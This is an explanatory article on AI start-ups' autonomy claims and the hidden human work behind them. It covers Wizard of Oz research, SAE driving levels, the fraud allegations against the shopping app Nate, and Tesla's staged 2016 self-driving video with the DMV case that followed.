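# AI start-ups' claims about autonomy: faked demonstrations, hidden human work and how to check them

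## What counts as autonomy, and what "fake it till you make it" means

An autonomy claim is a public statement that a system does a task without human help, under conditions that the speaker states or implies. Technology companies make such claims about shopping apps, cars, humanoid robots and programs that write software, often through a demonstration or a short video. Some are false, and others are true only in a narrower sense than the audience understands. "Fake it till you make it" is the usual name for one way of making a false claim, in which a company presents a product as if it already worked and expects to build the missing part later, while people quietly do the work. AI washing is a broader term for any false or exaggerated statement about a product's use of artificial intelligence (AI).

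Presenting human work as a machine's is older than computers. In the early 1770s the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen began showing the Mechanical Turk, a robed figure that appeared to play full games of chess, and he would open it to show observers the clockwork. According to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*, a human player hid in a chamber beneath the board and worked the figure by candlelight. The article's modern examples include X.ai, which advertised an automated assistant for scheduling meetings. Bloomberg reported in 2016 that human trainers were reviewing almost all of the assistant's incoming e-mail.

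Like Kempelen's audience, anyone watching a demonstration faces the question of who or what is doing the work. Watching more closely may not settle it. Vora and Atanasoski (2026) point out in *AI's AURA* that users can experience a single character, "the robot" or "the assistant", even when remote operators supply part of the performance. Knowing that a person helped is also not enough to judge an autonomy claim, because people help machines in several ways, and only some of them make the claim false.

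### Forms of human involvement

With scripted motion, a programmer fixes the movements in advance and the machine replays them. Nobody touches the controls during the demonstration, so a claim of "no human help" is literally true, but the machine is not responding to its surroundings. A robot scripted to pick up a cup will miss it if someone moves the cup ten centimetres.

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a machine's movements from a distance, which can mean from a few metres away or from another continent. *Performing Automation* (Pendergrast, 2022) describes an example of each. In the mid-1990s, a pizza arcade in South Dakota had a robotic waiter on a tricycle called Wilbur the Coyote. A teenage employee behind a one-way mirror steered Wilbur along a track and spoke the lines into a microphone. The later example is the Kiwibot, a small "autonomous" food-delivery robot on American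 college campuses that workers in Medellín, Colombia, piloted remotely.

Remote assistance can look like remote driving to a bystander, but the distant person gives advice or confirmation while the system keeps control of its own movements. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines the boundary precisely. In one of its examples, a driverless car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In another, the assistant supplies a new path around roadworks and the car follows it. If the distant person brakes or steers in real time, the standard counts this as remote driving, which "is not driving automation". It avoids the word "teleoperation" because the literature defines it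 inconsistently. Robotaxi companies keep remote staff, and much of the argument about their cars is over whether those staff assist or drive. The distinction doesn't depend on how often the staff help, so a car that needed advice at every junction would still be receiving only assistance.

On-site supervision means that a person stands beside the machine, or sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Even a supervisor who does nothing visible during the demonstration can matter a great deal, because the company might not be willing to run the machine there without one.

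Sometimes people finish tasks that the software fails to complete, and a customer who sees only the result cannot tell. According to US prosecutors, the shopping app Nate used people in this way to complete purchases that its customers and investors believed software was making.

Finally, people label recordings to show what the system got right and wrong, so that engineers can train the next version. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* sorts the online piecework behind AI products into preparation, verification and impersonation. A company can truthfully claim autonomy if people prepare its training data, but not if they impersonate its software. Verification is harder to classify, but I think it depends on timing. A check that can change the result before the customer receives it is part of the task, while a check made a week later to improve the model is not. An intervention here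 means any human action during a task that changes what the system does or completes part of the task.

### The driving levels

SAE International's standard scale of automation for road driving has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At both levels the driver watches the road and supervises. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that a person whom the system's designers expect to pay attention is still driving. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 system also works only in set conditions, such as one city centre or dry daylight, but it copes with its own failures, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, so nobody has to be ready to take over. A Level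 5 system can drive in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could handle.

SAE levels are weaker evidence of autonomy than they sound, because the manufacturer assigns the level based on what the designers intend the feature to do. SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify it. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits at the wheel and intervenes, so a company can use the label correctly for a car that it would not yet send out with nobody inside. But a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over when it fails belongs at Level 3, even if the company advertises a higher level.

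The standard does not use the word "autonomous" for any of this, partly because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication with outsiders for important functions, which is often what a viewer wants to know.

### The four parts of a claim

A complete autonomy claim specifies the task, the operating conditions, the success rate and the human help. For example, the maker of an imaginary delivery robot might say that it carries a meal up to one kilometre from restaurant to street door, on pavements and in dry daylight, that it succeeds on 97 of 100 attempts, and that a remote operator takes over at some point on one trip in ten. Publicity usually gives only the task, as in "our robot delivers meals". A video of a successful take shows that the task was done once, but not how many takes failed.

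The fried-chicken chain Bojangles uses an AI agent named Bo-Linda, from the Israeli firm Hi-Auto, to take drive-through orders. Its website, quoted in 404 Media's *The Real Future of AI Is Ordering Mid Chicken at Bojangles*, says Bo-Linda can take orders "with no human intervention" at least 96% of the time. This is better than most claims because it covers the task, a rate and the human help. But it doesn't specify whether an order counts as a success if the customer has to correct it at the window, or whether the figure holds during a noisy lunch hour.

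The figure Bojangles gives resembles an automation rate, or the share of attempted tasks completed with no human action. That rate depends on what counts as a task. Suppose the imaginary robot makes 100 trips, each one kilometre long, lasting 20 minutes and including ten road crossings. On 50 of them, it gets stuck at one crossing, and a remote operator takes over for two minutes, mostly to wait for a gap in the traffic, and then drives it ten metres to the other side.

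| What the company counts | Total | With human help | Share without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Road crossings | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Minutes of operation | 2,000 | 100 | 95% |
| Metres travelled | 100,000 | 500 | 99.5% |

This robot can truthfully be described as both "95% autonomous" and "helped on half its trips". Neither denominator is dishonest in itself, since they answer different questions. The share of minutes is useful for working out the wage bill, because one operator could serve up to 20 robots if the calls for help never overlapped. To judge whether the robot could do the job alone, a reader should look at trips, since half of the meals would not arrive without the operator. The service offered is meal delivery, so the proper automation rate is 50%.

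The company can also raise the rate by leaving some trips out of the total. If 20 of the 100 trips took place in rain and the robot needed help on all 20, excluding them raises the rate from 50% to 62.5% (50 trips out of 80). The higher figure is misleading unless the company says it covers only dry weather.

The definition of success can also change the figure. Kelley's *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984) describes CAL, a program that let people keep an appointment calendar by typing ordinary English. In the final test, six people stored 87 appointments. Three entries were wrong and went unnoticed, which gives a success rate of 97%. Users noticed and corrected two more, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 94%. Adding the two that CAL gave up on lowers it to 92%, and adding the five that needed a clarifying exchange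 with the user lowers it to 86%. Kelley published the whole range and explained each step, but a marketing department would probably have reported only the 97%. The users' corrections are also human help, supplied by the customer instead of the company.

### The Wizard of Oz technique

CAL came out of an experiment that used a hidden human. Kelley coined the name "Wizard of Oz" for the method around 1980, as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, after the story in which a man behind a curtain operates the wizard. Kelley's study also had a real curtain. In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley (2018) acknowledges that other researchers in the same laboratory had already run studies with an "experimenter in the loop".

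Kelley first wrote the database functions and interviewed 23 professionals about how they kept their calendars. In the first run the program could not process language at all, so Kelley simulated that part entirely and collected the sentences that people naturally typed. Kelley used these to write a first language processor. Fifteen more participants then used the program while Kelley secretly intercepted messages and stepped in when it made mistakes, enlarging its dictionaries after each session. Kelley withdrew once the program needed very few interventions. Six new participants then used CAL with no assistance, and every performance figure above comes from them.

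Participants in the assisted sessions did not know about the helper. Kelley told them only that the experimenter would be next door, keeping "more or less of an eye" on the printout. The technique therefore involves mild deceit, and Kelley later said he hoped researchers always disclose it in the debriefing.

Researchers still use it because it lets them study how people treat a machine that nobody has built yet. In the field study *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), one researcher remotely drove a robot to a spot where it appeared to get stuck, to see whether passers-by would help. A second researcher listened through a video call and chose the robot's on-screen replies from a set of prepared phrases. After each successful encounter and follow-up interview, the first researcher drove the robot back and waited, so that the next passers-by would not have seen the trick. The findings did not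 depend on whether the robot could navigate a street by itself.

*Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) notes that human-robot interaction research has no standard practice for such studies. It argues that participants must come to understand what the robot can really do, because they will carry their expectations to the next robot. For experiments with robots that run on language models, *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) recommends approval from an ethics board and a warning beforehand about possible deception, or at least a thorough debriefing.

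The technique becomes real deception when the audience is never told and relies on the false impression. Pendergrast argues that Wilbur the Coyote was no more a fraud than an actor who plays a doctor on television, because the diners were happy to play along. That seems right for a pizza arcade, where nobody made decisions based on the coyote's intelligence. Pendergrast extends the defence to performers in robot suits at technology events, but it is weaker there because some of the audience may be deciding whether to invest.

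Users of an app can also rely on the impression that it is autonomous. In *The ethical and legal ramifications of using pseudo-AI*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites Osaka University research that found people disclose more, especially sensitive information, to an AI than to a human. A worker who secretly stands in for the software may therefore read things that the user would have kept from a person. IAPP accepts workers standing in for software in a closed trial whose users know about them.

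### "Fake it till you make it" and its critics

Start-ups have a practical reason to begin with human workers. The Social Science Research Council's *The Rise of 'Pseudo-AI'* quotes Gregory Koberger, chief executive of the software company ReadMe, who described the approach as "prototyping the AI with human beings". Koberger acknowledged that it does not scale, but said it lets a company "build something and skip the hard part early on". Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that some companies seem to regard the human workers as an interim step while the automation improves.

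Kelley also treated the human as an interim step, but Kelley's plan included removing the helper and then a test the program had to pass alone. A company that is already selling the product faces no such test. If the automation stalls, the company can keep paying people and describing their work as software. That description is false even if the company sincerely intends to build the missing part.

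Critics took up two names for the result in the summer of 2018. In July the journalist Olivia Solon wrote in the Guardian about the rise of "pseudo-AI", which Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) summarised as products that have humans quietly do the dirty work. In August the writer Astra Taylor used the word "fauxtomation" in *The Automation Charade*, an essay in the technology magazine Logic's *Failure* issue (2018). Taylor's main complaint was that by "giving automation more credit than it's actually due", people fail to see and value the work of other people. On that view, a product can be fauxtomation even if it works perfectly and no customer loses money.

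"Pseudo-AI" is closer to an accusation of fraud, but the term is loose. IAPP applies it to any human work that a company eventually intends an AI to do, or that supplements an AI still under development, including the work of preparing training examples and correcting mistakes. Almost every machine-learning product fits that definition at some stage, so the label does not show that a company lied. Whether it lied depends on what the workers did, when they did it and what the company told the people relying on it.

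## Nate: a shopping app whose AI was people

Nate was a New York start-up that promised its mobile app would do the tedious part of buying things online. Albert Saniger founded it in 2018 and opened the app to the public in July 2020. In April 2025, more than two years after the company closed, US authorities accused Saniger of telling investors that AI completed the purchases when people, mostly in the Philippines, were completing them.

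The most detailed account is the *Complaint* (2025) in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares, sues Saniger for fraud. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the federal criminal charges against him. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, so the details below about the company's inner workings are allegations, although journalists independently reported some of them three years earlier.

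### What the app promised

A customer who found a pair of sneakers on a retailer's website could open Nate and tap "buy". The app would then choose the right size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order. Saniger told the start-up news site AlleyWatch that Nate charged $1 per purchase.

Nate's selling point was that its app would work in any online shop. In a June 2021 press release, the company put the number of American shops at 2.1 million and described its product as "humans decide, machines execute". Shop websites differ in layout and change often, so software that could use all of them would have to understand an unfamiliar page, as a shopper does. According to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI allegedly defrauded*, Saniger promised "deep learning models" that would buy an item in under three seconds, and a product that could handle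 10,000 transactions a day.

Investors had a financial reason to care who did the work, because software can process another thousand orders at little extra cost, while a call centre has to pay for the time each one takes. Combs (2025), in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged*, reports that Nate told investors the business could grow because no humans were involved.

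### What happened to an order

The SEC alleges that during the first round of fundraising, Nate sent each order to contractors, most of them in the Philippines, who completed it by hand. The U.S. Attorney's Office describes a call centre with hundreds of these "purchasing assistants". So when a customer tapped to buy and paid a dollar to avoid filling in the retailer's form, a contractor opened the retailer's page and filled it in.

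Nate did try to build the software. Prosecutors say Saniger acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the software never completed purchases consistently. Gizmodo's *CEO Faces Fraud Charge After AI Shopping App Allegedly Found Using Humans* quotes a 2022 news report that explains why this was difficult. The software had to find the right buttons on each page, such as "add to cart", without being blocked by the trackers that retailers use to catch automated visitors.

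In October 2021 a storm in the Philippines left Nate with a backlog of orders. PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025) quotes the indictment, which alleges that Saniger then had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania as a backup. A storm near a call centre would have had little effect on the orders if software had been completing them.

That autumn, as the holiday shopping season approached, Saniger allegedly told his engineers to build bots, simple programs that can buy only from the websites they have been prepared for. Saniger had called such programs "dumb bots", and Nate had said in an early presentation that they "crash every time the merchant adds a new product". The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) quotes an assurance to one investor that Nate was "not a bot, or a combo of bots".

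For the later period, when Nate used bots, the accusation is partly about the kind of software and only partly about hidden human workers. When a bot completed an order alone, a claim that the order was automated would have been true. But Nate had promised software that could understand any shop. A bot that has to be prepared for each site, and repaired when the site changes, could not cover 2.1 million shops without an enormous amount of upkeep.

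### Claims and internal facts by date

Saniger raised money in two main rounds, a seed round (the first substantial investment in a start-up) and a larger Series A round a year later. He used a pitch deck (slides for prospective investors) for each round. The right-hand column below gives the authorities' allegations.

| Date | What investors or the public heard | What was allegedly happening inside |
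|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 to April 2020 | The seed deck describes an assistant that can buy online "without human intervention". Saniger tells one fund that an order takes 10 seconds on average. | Nate has no working AI model, and every order needs manual processing. |
| 28 February 2020 | Saniger gives a success rate of 93% to 97%. | People complete virtually all orders. |
| February to June 2021 | The Series A deck describes neural networks that shop "in the same way consumers do". | Few if any orders go through without manual work. |
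| June 2021 | On 17 June, Nate announces the new funding and advertises "AI technology that navigates the web the way humans would". | On 11 June, an employee tells Saniger in a workplace chat that the automation rate is "essentially zero". |
| Autumn 2021 | Saniger has repeatedly said that Nate does not use bots. | Engineers build bots, which work alongside the call centres. |

An employee of a venture capital fund, which the SEC calls Investor A, asked for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied in February 2020 that "if you look at the automation piece only", and assume a user base that fairly represents the whole world, "success ranges from 93% to 97%". He put the rate above 99% for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most. These figures excluded failures such as a declined card or an item out of stock.

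That exclusion is reasonable, since neither problem has much to do with the software. But the employee asked how often people had to help, and Saniger answered with a success rate. If contractors complete 97 of 100 orders by hand, the success rate is 97% and the automation rate is zero. He also assumed an imaginary user base, which made his answer to a question about "today" closer to an estimate. The words "automation piece" make it hard to read the figure as including manual work, though Saniger could perhaps argue that he was describing how the software ought to perform. The SEC says his answer implied that most purchases needed no human.

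Investor A invested $4 million on 2 April 2020, six days after another fund invested the same amount. The Series A round raised about $34 million more by the SEC's count, bringing the total to more than $42 million. Nate announced that round as $38 million.

In June 2021 Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the Series A investors. That money went to him, while the rest went to the company, which could have used it to build the missing technology. The sale is weak evidence about what he believed, because founders who still believe in their product often sell some shares during a funding round. The complaint gives only the month of the sale, so it doesn't show whether he sold before or after the "essentially zero" message.

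### How the alleged deception survived investors' checks

Before investing, Investor A had an employee buy something from an online retailer through the app. Saniger arranged the test, and the purchase appeared to go through. The employee came away believing the app worked as described.

The test could not have shown whether software or a contractor made the purchase, because both produce the same result, an order at the retailer. Suppose an investor thinks it equally likely that software or hidden people are doing the work, and that either would complete 95% of test orders. The two explanations remain equally likely after one success or ten. If people would complete 99% instead, ten successes in a row lower the probability of software from 50% to about 40%. A successful purchase shows only that Nate had some way of fulfilling an order, which nobody disputed.

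Speed was a better clue. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nate sometimes placed orders hours after customers tapped the button, which does not fit a claim of 10 seconds, let alone three. Investors might have noticed such delays, but Saniger allegedly prevented this by requiring engineers to stand by during product demonstrations and complete any test purchase an investor made.

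Saniger allegedly gave the engineers a "VIP" list of investors' e-mail addresses so that workers could promptly process orders the investors later placed on their own. In the passage that Gizmodo reproduces, Paul Hudson of the investment firm Glade Brook ordered Levi's jeans through Nate, and Saniger alerted colleagues in a dedicated chat channel that the order needed processing right away. Trying the app at home without telling anyone was therefore an independent test only if the investor used an e-mail address that Nate did not recognise.

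Nate had an internal "automation rate dashboard" that showed how much of the work software was doing, which would have settled the matter. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and justified this by calling the data a "trade secret". The excuse was plausible because many companies guard their performance data, but a company can show a trade secret to a serious investor under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses to do so for the central claim of its business, that should count against the claim.

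Saniger also allegedly instructed the automation engineers not to tell other employees how the AI was progressing, so most staff could not have corrected the impression of an investor who interviewed them. The contractors were also a risk, because anyone could look for them online. *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, by Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault, describes the indictment's allegation that Saniger directed the contractors to remove references to Nate from their social media.

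Prosecutors say Saniger repeatedly told investors that the app was fully automated except for "edge cases", the unusual orders that the AI could not complete. This gave him an explanation if an investor heard about human workers, and it sounded candid because almost every automated product has some edge cases. It would have been misleading without a figure for how many orders were edge cases, because nearly all of them were, according to the government.

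Gizmodo argues that nobody should feel much sympathy for Nate's investors, who are professionals paid to check such things. They could certainly have pressed harder for the dashboard. But Investor A tried the product and asked how often humans stepped in, which is more than many buyers would do, and if the allegations are true, it received a false answer.

Customers had fewer means of checking, though their privacy was at stake. Nate advertised that it "never compromises consumer privacy", but customers did not know that workers were typing their details into retailers' websites. Both cases against Saniger concern what he told investors, not what Nate told its customers.

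### Exposure and collapse

Malique Morris exposed the arrangement in The Information in June 2022. Two people with direct knowledge of Nate's practices told him that workers in the Philippines had entered customers' data by hand for a significant portion of transactions in 2021. The article put the share at between 60% and 100%. Nate called the figures "incorrect", according to The Verge (2022). Another source, who knew about the fundraising talks, said that Nate had not disclosed the manual work to at least some potential investors.

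The range fits the government's later account fairly well. The 100% matches the "essentially zero" automation of June 2021, and one would expect a lower manual share once the bots were running. Even at 60%, people were completing most of the orders.

Saniger allegedly responded by telling investors that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payments risk, labelling and training data, and edge cases. A company can truthfully call its app autonomous if people label the training data, but not if they complete customers' purchases.

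Nate was planning a Series B funding round and could not complete it after the article appeared. The exposure may not have been the only reason. The Information had also found that few people were using the app. Late in 2021 Nate offered new customers $50 to spend, and some opened several accounts to collect it repeatedly. Orders surged, then fell back to their earlier level when the offer ended around Christmas. A company with so few users might have struggled to raise money even if its software had worked.

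Nate laid off about 30 workers in August 2022, after an earlier cut of 20% of its staff. In December, content creators who had promoted the app complained that their credits had vanished, including one who said they had had $4,000 left to spend. The Information later reported that the app had stopped processing payments and that most of the remaining staff had gone. Saniger dissolved the company in January 2023 through an assignment for the benefit of creditors, a state-law procedure similar to bankruptcy. Shareholders received nothing, and the SEC puts their losses in the tens of millions of dollars.

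### The cases against Saniger

The SEC and the prosecutors both acted on 9 April 2025. The indictment charges Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication), each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. In its civil case, the SEC wants him to give up any unlawful gains with interest, pay penalties and be barred by a court from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

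Both cases moved slowly because Saniger was living in Barcelona. *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing* (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, 2025) reported that both were dormant in July 2025 and that the SEC had still not been able to serve him with its complaint. Saniger later waived extradition. *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (MLex, 2025) reported in December that he had entered his plea and been released on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain.

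In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described both cases as still in their early stages. The criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November. The SEC had served Saniger in Spain, and the first conference in the civil case was due on 26 June. There appears to be no public report of a verdict or settlement in either case since.

### Where optimism ends and fraud begins

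In the indictment, the authorities accept that Saniger was trying to automate purchases with AI. Combs quotes its statement that this "was always the goal" but "was never the reality". They accuse him of describing the goal as a present fact, not of lying about his plans. "Our neural networks transact on websites" is a claim about what the product does now, so it was either true or false when Saniger showed someone the slide. A forecast such as "We expect our AI to complete nine orders in ten by next year" would have let investors decide how much to trust it.

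A trial would have to establish what Saniger knew on each of those days. The strongest document the SEC cites is the "essentially zero" message, but it was written 15 months after the 93% to 97% answer, in the closing weeks of the Series A round. For the earlier period, the complaint relies on regular updates from engineering leads, who told Saniger "at various times" that they had no working AI. The engineers' testimony and any written updates from early 2020 could therefore matter a great deal. The alleged secrecy also supports the government's case, because someone who believed the manual work was a minor supplement would have had less reason to hide the dashboard. A jury would have to weigh that against the trade-secret explanation.

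Quinn Emanuel considers this the first AI disclosure case to head towards trial instead of settling, and expects a verdict either to validate the authorities' approach or to show its limits. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports a similar case outside AI, in which a federal jury in California found in August 2026 that a founder had deceived investors by saying an unfinished automated trading platform was already running.

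A conviction of Saniger might give other companies limited guidance, because an automation rate near zero is an easy case. A founder whose software completes 60% of orders would still not know how to describe the other 40%. The months after autumn 2021 are closer to that situation, since bots were then doing part of the work while Saniger was seeking more money. If the court rules separately on what he told investors in that period, the ruling could show how much human help a company may leave unmentioned, or how simple its undisclosed program may be, when it says that AI does the job.

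## Tesla's 2016 self-driving video and what followed

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself across part of the San Francisco Bay Area while the man in the driver's seat kept his hands off the wheel. The car did complete the drive at least once, whereas Nate's software, by the SEC's account, could not do its task when Saniger first advertised it. The dispute over Tesla's video is about what the company left out and about an opening caption that made an experiment sound like a finished product.

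Tesla was no longer a start-up. It already sold cars with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise.

### How Tesla made the film

The film accompanied Tesla's announcement on 19 October 2016 that every car it produced would now have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety well above a human driver's. It opens with the caption "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", then adds that he is doing nothing and that "the car is driving itself". A Model X then drives through side streets and along a highway to Tesla's headquarters, where it parks itself, to the Rolling Stones' "Paint It, Black". The Autopian gives the running time as 3 minutes 45 seconds, with some sections sped up. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared the film on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all) thru urban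 streets".

The fullest account of the filming comes from Ashok Elluswamy, an engineer on the Autopilot team in 2016 who later became director of Autopilot software. He gave a sworn deposition in July 2022 in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in Mountain View, California, in 2018 with Autopilot on. Reuters obtained the transcript and published parts of it in January 2023, in a report that Claims Journal carried.

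Elluswamy testified that the team chose the route in advance, from a house in Menlo Park to the headquarters in Palo Alto, and used a three-dimensional map of it. Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged* quotes him as saying that the car "was using additional premapped information". Such a map makes the task much easier because it gives the car the locations of lanes, stop lines and traffic lights. The car then only has to detect whether a light is red or green, without having to find the light first. Customers' cars had no such map and, unlike the car in the film, could not stop at a red light or pull away at a green one.

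Elluswamy sat in the back seat during some of the filming. According to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*, the team needed several takes to get a run without anyone intervening. When the engineers tried to show the car parking with no driver, it hit a fence in Tesla's car park. The New York Times had reported in 2021, citing anonymous employees, that the car hit a roadside barrier on Tesla property during filming and needed repairs. This was probably the same accident.

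Tesla's own test figures suggest how often a run failed. California makes companies that test self-driving cars report their disengagements, when the system switches off or the test driver takes over. Electrek's *Here’s the real story behind Tesla’s ‘staged’ self-driving video* gives Tesla's total for 2016 as 168 disengagements in 550 miles. Stumpf (2023), in *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*, adds that Tesla drove 530 of those miles in October and puts the average distance between interventions at 2.94 miles. If interventions came at random, about once every three miles on average, a car would finish a six-mile trip without one about one time in seven. A team that could repeat the trip for a week could therefore expect to film a run with no interventions.

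### Whether the caption was true

When the Huang family's lawyer asked whether the film showed what a production car could do at the time, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said the film was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get in 2016.

Internal e-mails support his account of the video's aim. Carscoops quotes one in which Musk told the team that because this was a demo, "it is fine to hardcode some of it", meaning that engineers could write in behaviour for this particular drive, and that Tesla would replace that code later in a software update. Musk added that he would be telling the world what the car "*will* be able" to do (his emphasis). But according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023), Musk also dictated the opening text. Both that text and his tweet are entirely in the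 present tense, so viewers were not told that he meant a future capability.

Electrek, an electric-car news site, defended the film in 2023. It argued that the car did drive the route by itself, using custom software and maps, and that Tesla "never claimed otherwise". This is a fair defence of the caption's last sentence, because by every account the car was driving itself in the take that Tesla used, and the man at the wheel was doing nothing.

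The first sentence is much harder to defend, because the man was not there only for legal reasons. Test drivers were taking over about once every three miles, and on a failed run the person in the driver's seat kept the car out of trouble. "Legal reasons" suggests that the technology was ready and that only the law still required a driver.

Zeus News reports that Tesla's page for the 2016 film presented it as an example of the self-driving hardware that came as standard in all its cars. A reader would reasonably assume that the car in the film was like the ones Tesla sold. Journalists also took the films at face value. When Tesla released a second one that November, Fortune (2016) reported that the car slowed for a swerving bicycle and stopped for pedestrians, "all without human intervention".

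The film stated the task but left out two other parts of a complete autonomy claim, the operating conditions (one mapped route) and the success rate, and it misdescribed the fourth, the human help. A caption could have fixed this by saying that a prototype had completed a mapped route after several attempts, and that Tesla hoped to offer customers the same ability later. That would have matched Elluswamy's defence exactly. Andrew McDevitt, the family's lawyer, told Reuters that it was "obviously misleading to feature that video without any disclaimer or asterisk".

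Electrek also points out that most of this was already known by 2023, because Tesla's disengagement report had been public since 2017. By contrast, Nate's equivalent figure was on a dashboard that Saniger allegedly kept from investors. Anyone who looked up Tesla's state filing could have learned that its test cars needed frequent help. But few car buyers read such filings, and Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*, notes that neither Tesla nor Musk mentioned the failed runs when they promoted the film.

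Nobody has shown that the film contributed to Huang's death. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that Huang's distraction and Autopilot's limitations probably caused the crash, and that Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers' attention contributed. Elluswamy testified that he saw no safety problem with Autopilot as long as drivers paid attention, but the driver in the film appeared not to need to.

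### From the film to the product names

Tesla made much the same claim in the names of its products. It sold a more ambitious package alongside Autopilot called "Full Self-Driving Capability", which also required the driver to supervise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading advertising over both names. TimesLIVE (2024) dates the first accusation to July 2022, while the DMV's account gives November 2023.

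The DMV's case concerned marketing from May 2021 on, so it did not cover the film. Besides the two names, the department objected to a sentence on Tesla's website about a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The sentence is close to the 2016 caption but adds "designed to". The DMV alleged that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still could not.

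Tesla gave two answers at a hearing in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Its lawyers pointed to the many notices telling drivers that they must supervise, and argued that "capability" referred to the future, when software updates would enable the cars to drive themselves. The second argument resembles Elluswamy's defence of the film and has the same weakness. A customer who pays thousands of dollars for "Full Self-Driving Capability" has some reason to think that the car can already drive itself. The first argument is better, since a driver who read the notices would know to supervise, but the notices would still be correcting an impression that the name had created.

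The administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, refused to dismiss the case and heard five days of evidence in July 2025. In a proposed decision that November, Cox found that both names were misleading and broke state law. Automotive Report's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license* says Cox concluded that Tesla had used deceptive marketing for years. Cox recommended suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days each.

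On 16 December 2025 the California DMV accepted the judge's findings but softened the penalties. According to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot". It would suspend Tesla's dealer licence only if the company failed to act. Some news reports instead give 90 days, which Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) describes as the time Tesla had to appeal or comply before any suspension could take effect.

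Tesla complied. It had already renamed the larger package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Electrek (2026) reports that in January 2026 Tesla went further than the DMV required and discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. From 14 February, it also sold the larger package only by subscription, at $99 a month, instead of for a single payment of $8,000. Electrek observes that the change steered owners towards the product they have to pay for. On 17 February the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

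Tesla avoided suspension because the DMV had made the penalty depend on the company's future conduct. Tesla had to stop using a word that it had used in the marketing at issue for more than four years, but its sales were not interrupted. The department had originally sought remedies that could include restitution, but the penalties it announced were licence suspensions, with no payment to customers.

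Tesla nevertheless sued to overturn the ruling. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* dates the complaint to 13 February. In it, Tesla objects that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser. Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, reports that Tesla wants a Los Angeles court to vacate the order as "deeply flawed". A win would remove the finding, though Tesla has already changed the names.

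### Whether the arrival of robotaxis redeems the claim

A more generous view of the film is that Musk was early rather than wrong. Electrek argued in 2023 that an ordinary customer's Tesla with the latest test software could already drive the same route. That view is stronger three years later because Tesla now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. It began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. On 3 September it started commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals.

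The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit examines how Tesla determined that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, and how far it relied on deciding that some of them do not apply to such a car. Because the audit concerns the vehicle's design and Tesla's evidence for it, it may reveal little about how well the software drives. In October NHTSA began a second review, this one about the driving, to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition includes three video links as evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries in connection with it, and the agency has not yet decided whether the petition deserves a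 full investigation.

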